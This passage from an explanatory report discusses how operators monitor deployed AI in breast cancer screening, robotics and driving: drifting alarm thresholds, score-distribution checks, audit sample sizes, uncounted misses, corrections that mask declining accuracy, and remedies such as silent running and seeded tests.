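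Monitors can drift too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold as a simulated robot works. It usually raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs, but on 19% to 37% when several failures came close together after conditions had drifted. The researchers let the monitor adjust its threshold only after successes, because adjusting it after failures can lead it to classify failures as normal. In one test, when it adjusted after every run, the share of failures it flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

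Even a correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 1,562 robot runs and simulated what would have happened with and without an intervention at many points in each. Some monitors that did well on the usual detection measures made the overall outcome worse once the researchers counted false alarms, bad timing and the drawbacks of intervening. An operator should therefore test the alarm and the response together, since a car that stops for every doubtful camera frame may cause more crashes than it prevents.

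### Shifts that appear within weeks

Operators can also look for changes across many cases without knowing which decisions were right. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) work for a company whose software scores mammograms from 1 to 10. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, they counted how many scans got each score at four US centres and compared the pattern with a reference from pre-release tests with the same software version, type of image and make of X-ray machine. They measured the match with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the patterns have the same shape.

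From April 2021 to December 2022, the four centres scored between 0.975 and 0.998. To see what a fault might look like, the researchers used the reference for the wrong make of machine, and the scores fell to between 0.364 and 0.825. They decided that any score below 0.95 should trigger an investigation. That threshold catches all four mismatches, while a standard significance test on the same data flagged only two.

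The 0.95 limit would have caused some unnecessary work, because one centre's worst month scored 0.923 in a period when Aguilar and colleagues concluded that the software was behaving as expected. The coefficient also can't show whether a change is dangerous. Aguilar and colleagues therefore added a measure of how far the scores have moved, because a fall in high scores with a rise in low ones could mean missed cancers.

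This kind of alarm works well for a fault that affects many scans, such as a new machine or the wrong software version. It can't detect an error that was already present in the reference scans. Blum and colleagues found that Philips scans got unusually low scores. If the reference were made from Philips scans, it would have the same low scores, and the alarm would not go off.

Monitoring the pattern of scores is also very poor at detecting errors in rare cases. Suppose six women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software gives all of them a 10. If a fault then gave all six a 1, the software would no longer detect any of the cancers, but the share of scans at each end of the scale would change by only 0.6 percentage points.

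Referral rates are easier to interpret because they count decisions rather than scores. Kelly and colleagues could compare the AI's recall rate with a human reader's for the same women before resetting the AI's cut-offs in London. This comparison helps distinguish a change in the AI from a change in the patients. But they warn that weekly variation makes drift hard to detect in this kind of screening.

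A rise in referrals can mean that the AI has become too cautious, that patients are sicker, or that a neighbouring clinic has closed. Accuracy figures also depend on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which the same software scores 94% on a test of mostly cats and 86% on a test of mostly dogs. An operator whose figures fell from 94% to 86% should check whether the mix of cases has changed before concluding that the software has got worse.

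If the software gives probabilities, an operator can check whether they still match outcomes. For example, about 80% of the cases rated at 0.8 should turn out positive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one method that tracks this match using actual outcomes, and another that estimates it from summaries of new patients, such as their average risk score. The estimate is available sooner, but it assumes that the relationship between those summaries and the software's accuracy hasn't changed, and drift can change it.

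### How long an audit takes

In an audit, people check a sample of cases that the AI decided or put in a low-risk tier. This measures mistakes directly, but it is slow when mistakes are rare.

Suppose a low-risk tier misses 0.5 cases of disease per 1,000, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to 1 per 1,000. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% *power*). If *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one, the usual formula for the number of cases is:

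*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.0005 and 0.001, *n* is about 16,000. Auditing that many cases at 100 a week takes 160 weeks, or just over three years.

The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of cases needed here. In 16,000 cases, the operator would expect 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate. If it raises the alarm at 13 misses, the chance of a false alarm is 6.4%, which is over the limit. If it waits for 14, the chance of detecting a doubling falls to 73%, which is below the target. Meeting both targets takes just over 18,000 cases, or about three and a half years.

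A tier that handles 70,000 cases a year would have missed more than 100 extra patients in the first three years. The audit also assumes that the auditors find every miss. If they find only half, the operator needs twice as many cases.

By the same formula, an operator needs only about 150 cases to detect a doubling of the referral rate from 5% to 10%. A clinic with 100 patients a week would have enough cases in two weeks, and it wouldn't have to audit any of them because it already records every referral. But the miss rate could double without any change in the referral rate.

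An operator could speed up the audit by concentrating on cases just below the cut-off. If half the misses were in the top fifth of the tier, an audit of that fifth would need about 6,400 cases, or a little over a year at the same pace. But it would not detect cases that the AI wrongly gave the lowest scores, so part of the audit should still sample the whole tier at random.

In practice, many hospitals do much less than this. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common method was comparing the AI's past results with radiologists' reports by hand. Automated monitoring was much rarer, and the main obstacles were a lack of time and money and uncertainty about how to do it. The researchers chose radiologists interested in AI, so other departments may well do less. They also cite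 a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

Outcomes and incident reports can reveal mistakes that an audit would miss, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Waymo's recalls, for example, followed encounters with floods, construction zones and school buses. An incident report can also include what the person involved believed, so it is one of the few routine sources that can reveal mode confusion. But someone has to notice a problem before they can report it, and Chow and colleagues found that users often didn't record AI errors because doing so added to their work.

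### Misses that nobody counts

When people stop checking the cases they hand to AI, its misses are hard to count, as with low-risk mammograms that no radiologist reads. Uncounted misses can make the AI look better than it is.

Suppose 60 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The AI refers 50 of them to a doctor, who confirms the diagnosis, and leaves the other 10 in a low-risk tier that nobody checks. The clinic's records list only the 50 patients the AI referred as having the disease, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 83%.

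Suppose the AI gets worse and refers only 40 of the 60. The records contain 40 patients with the disease, and the AI referred all of them, so its apparent sensitivity is still 100%. The only visible change is that the clinic finds less disease, which could look like good news. If the 20 missed patients later turn up at another hospital, somebody has to connect them with the original decision.

The clinic can easily measure false alarms, because a doctor sees everyone the AI refers. It therefore has good data on false alarms but almost none on misses. If it adjusts the cut-off using only the data it has, it will tend to make the AI refer fewer people, and misses will increase.

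### Corrections that hide a decline

Checking every case creates a different problem. Azevedo describes how corrections hide the AI's errors, and they can also hide a decline in its accuracy. If the AI is right a share *s* of the time and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, the share of finished work that is right is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

Suppose reviewers correct 70% of the AI's errors. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, it makes twice as many errors, but the accuracy of the finished work falls only from 97% to 94%. A manager who looks at the final figure will see a drop of three points.

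The correction rate is a better signal. In this example it doubles, from 7% of cases to 14%. But the signal is reliable only if the reviewers stay equally careful. If they tire or start to trust the AI and catch only 35% of its errors, the correction rate will stay at 7% while the accuracy of the finished work falls to 87%.

Azevedo proposes recording the AI's accuracy before and after correction, and basing decisions about its authority on its accuracy before correction. In his simulations, a policy that used only corrected results gave the AI 36% more authority than its own performance justified. Masking also built up when one AI system's corrected work became the input to another. These results come from simulations that share the theory's assumptions and from one partly reconstructed software project, so the 36% shouldn't be taken as typical. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the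 simulations, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

To measure the AI's accuracy before reviewers correct it, an operator needs an independent judgement of what the AI got right. The reviewers' corrections aren't enough, because they leave out the errors the reviewers missed.

### What the remedies cost

Silent running avoids both blind spots while it lasts, because people decide every case without the AI's help. The operator can then compare their decisions with the AI's and follow up the disagreements. In London it also revealed practical problems, such as national screening software that couldn't automatically record the AI's results. However, the operator pays for the AI and saves no labour. Silent running also can't show how people will behave once they see the AI's advice, so it won't reveal mode confusion or careless reviewing. Its results go out of date, so an operator should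 repeat it after a major software update or a change of equipment.

Random double-checking keeps some of that protection after the AI goes live. A person checks a random sample of the cases the AI handled alone, preferably without seeing its answer, since knowing that the AI rated a scan "low-risk" could make the checker less careful. This is the most direct way to count misses. At the earlier figure of £5 per review, 16,000 checks would cost £80,000, which is affordable for a national programme but probably not for a single clinic.

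Clinics could share that work. If 50 of them each checked 100 cases a week and pooled the results, they would reach 16,000 in just over three weeks. They would need to use the same software and count misses the same way. They should also keep separate figures for each type of machine, or a serious fault at a few sites could go unnoticed in the average.

Seeded tests need far fewer cases. The operator mixes in cases with known answers, such as old scans from women who turned out to have cancer, and counts how many the AI flags. About 70 seeded cancers would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with the same false-alarm rate and power as before, because every seeded cancer tests sensitivity. Seeded errors can also show how many mistakes human reviewers catch, which the operator needs to know to account for masking.

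Old scans come from old machines, however, so they can't reveal a problem with new machines. The operator has to keep adding recent cases and make sure that the AI's developers haven't used them for training. It also has to remove every seeded case before that case affects a real patient's care. Reviewers who learn to recognise the seeded cases may be careful only with those.

Mandatory incident reports would address the patchy reporting that Chow and colleagues describe. The UK's registry of AI in radiology is voluntary and records where hospitals use the software but not how well it performs. A legal duty to report would help connect rare events at different hospitals, each of which might otherwise look like a one-off. But reporting would take up staff time, and people might leave out errors they could be blamed for. Nobody could calculate an error rate from the reports unless operators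 also said how many cases they handled, and misses that nobody noticed would still go unreported.
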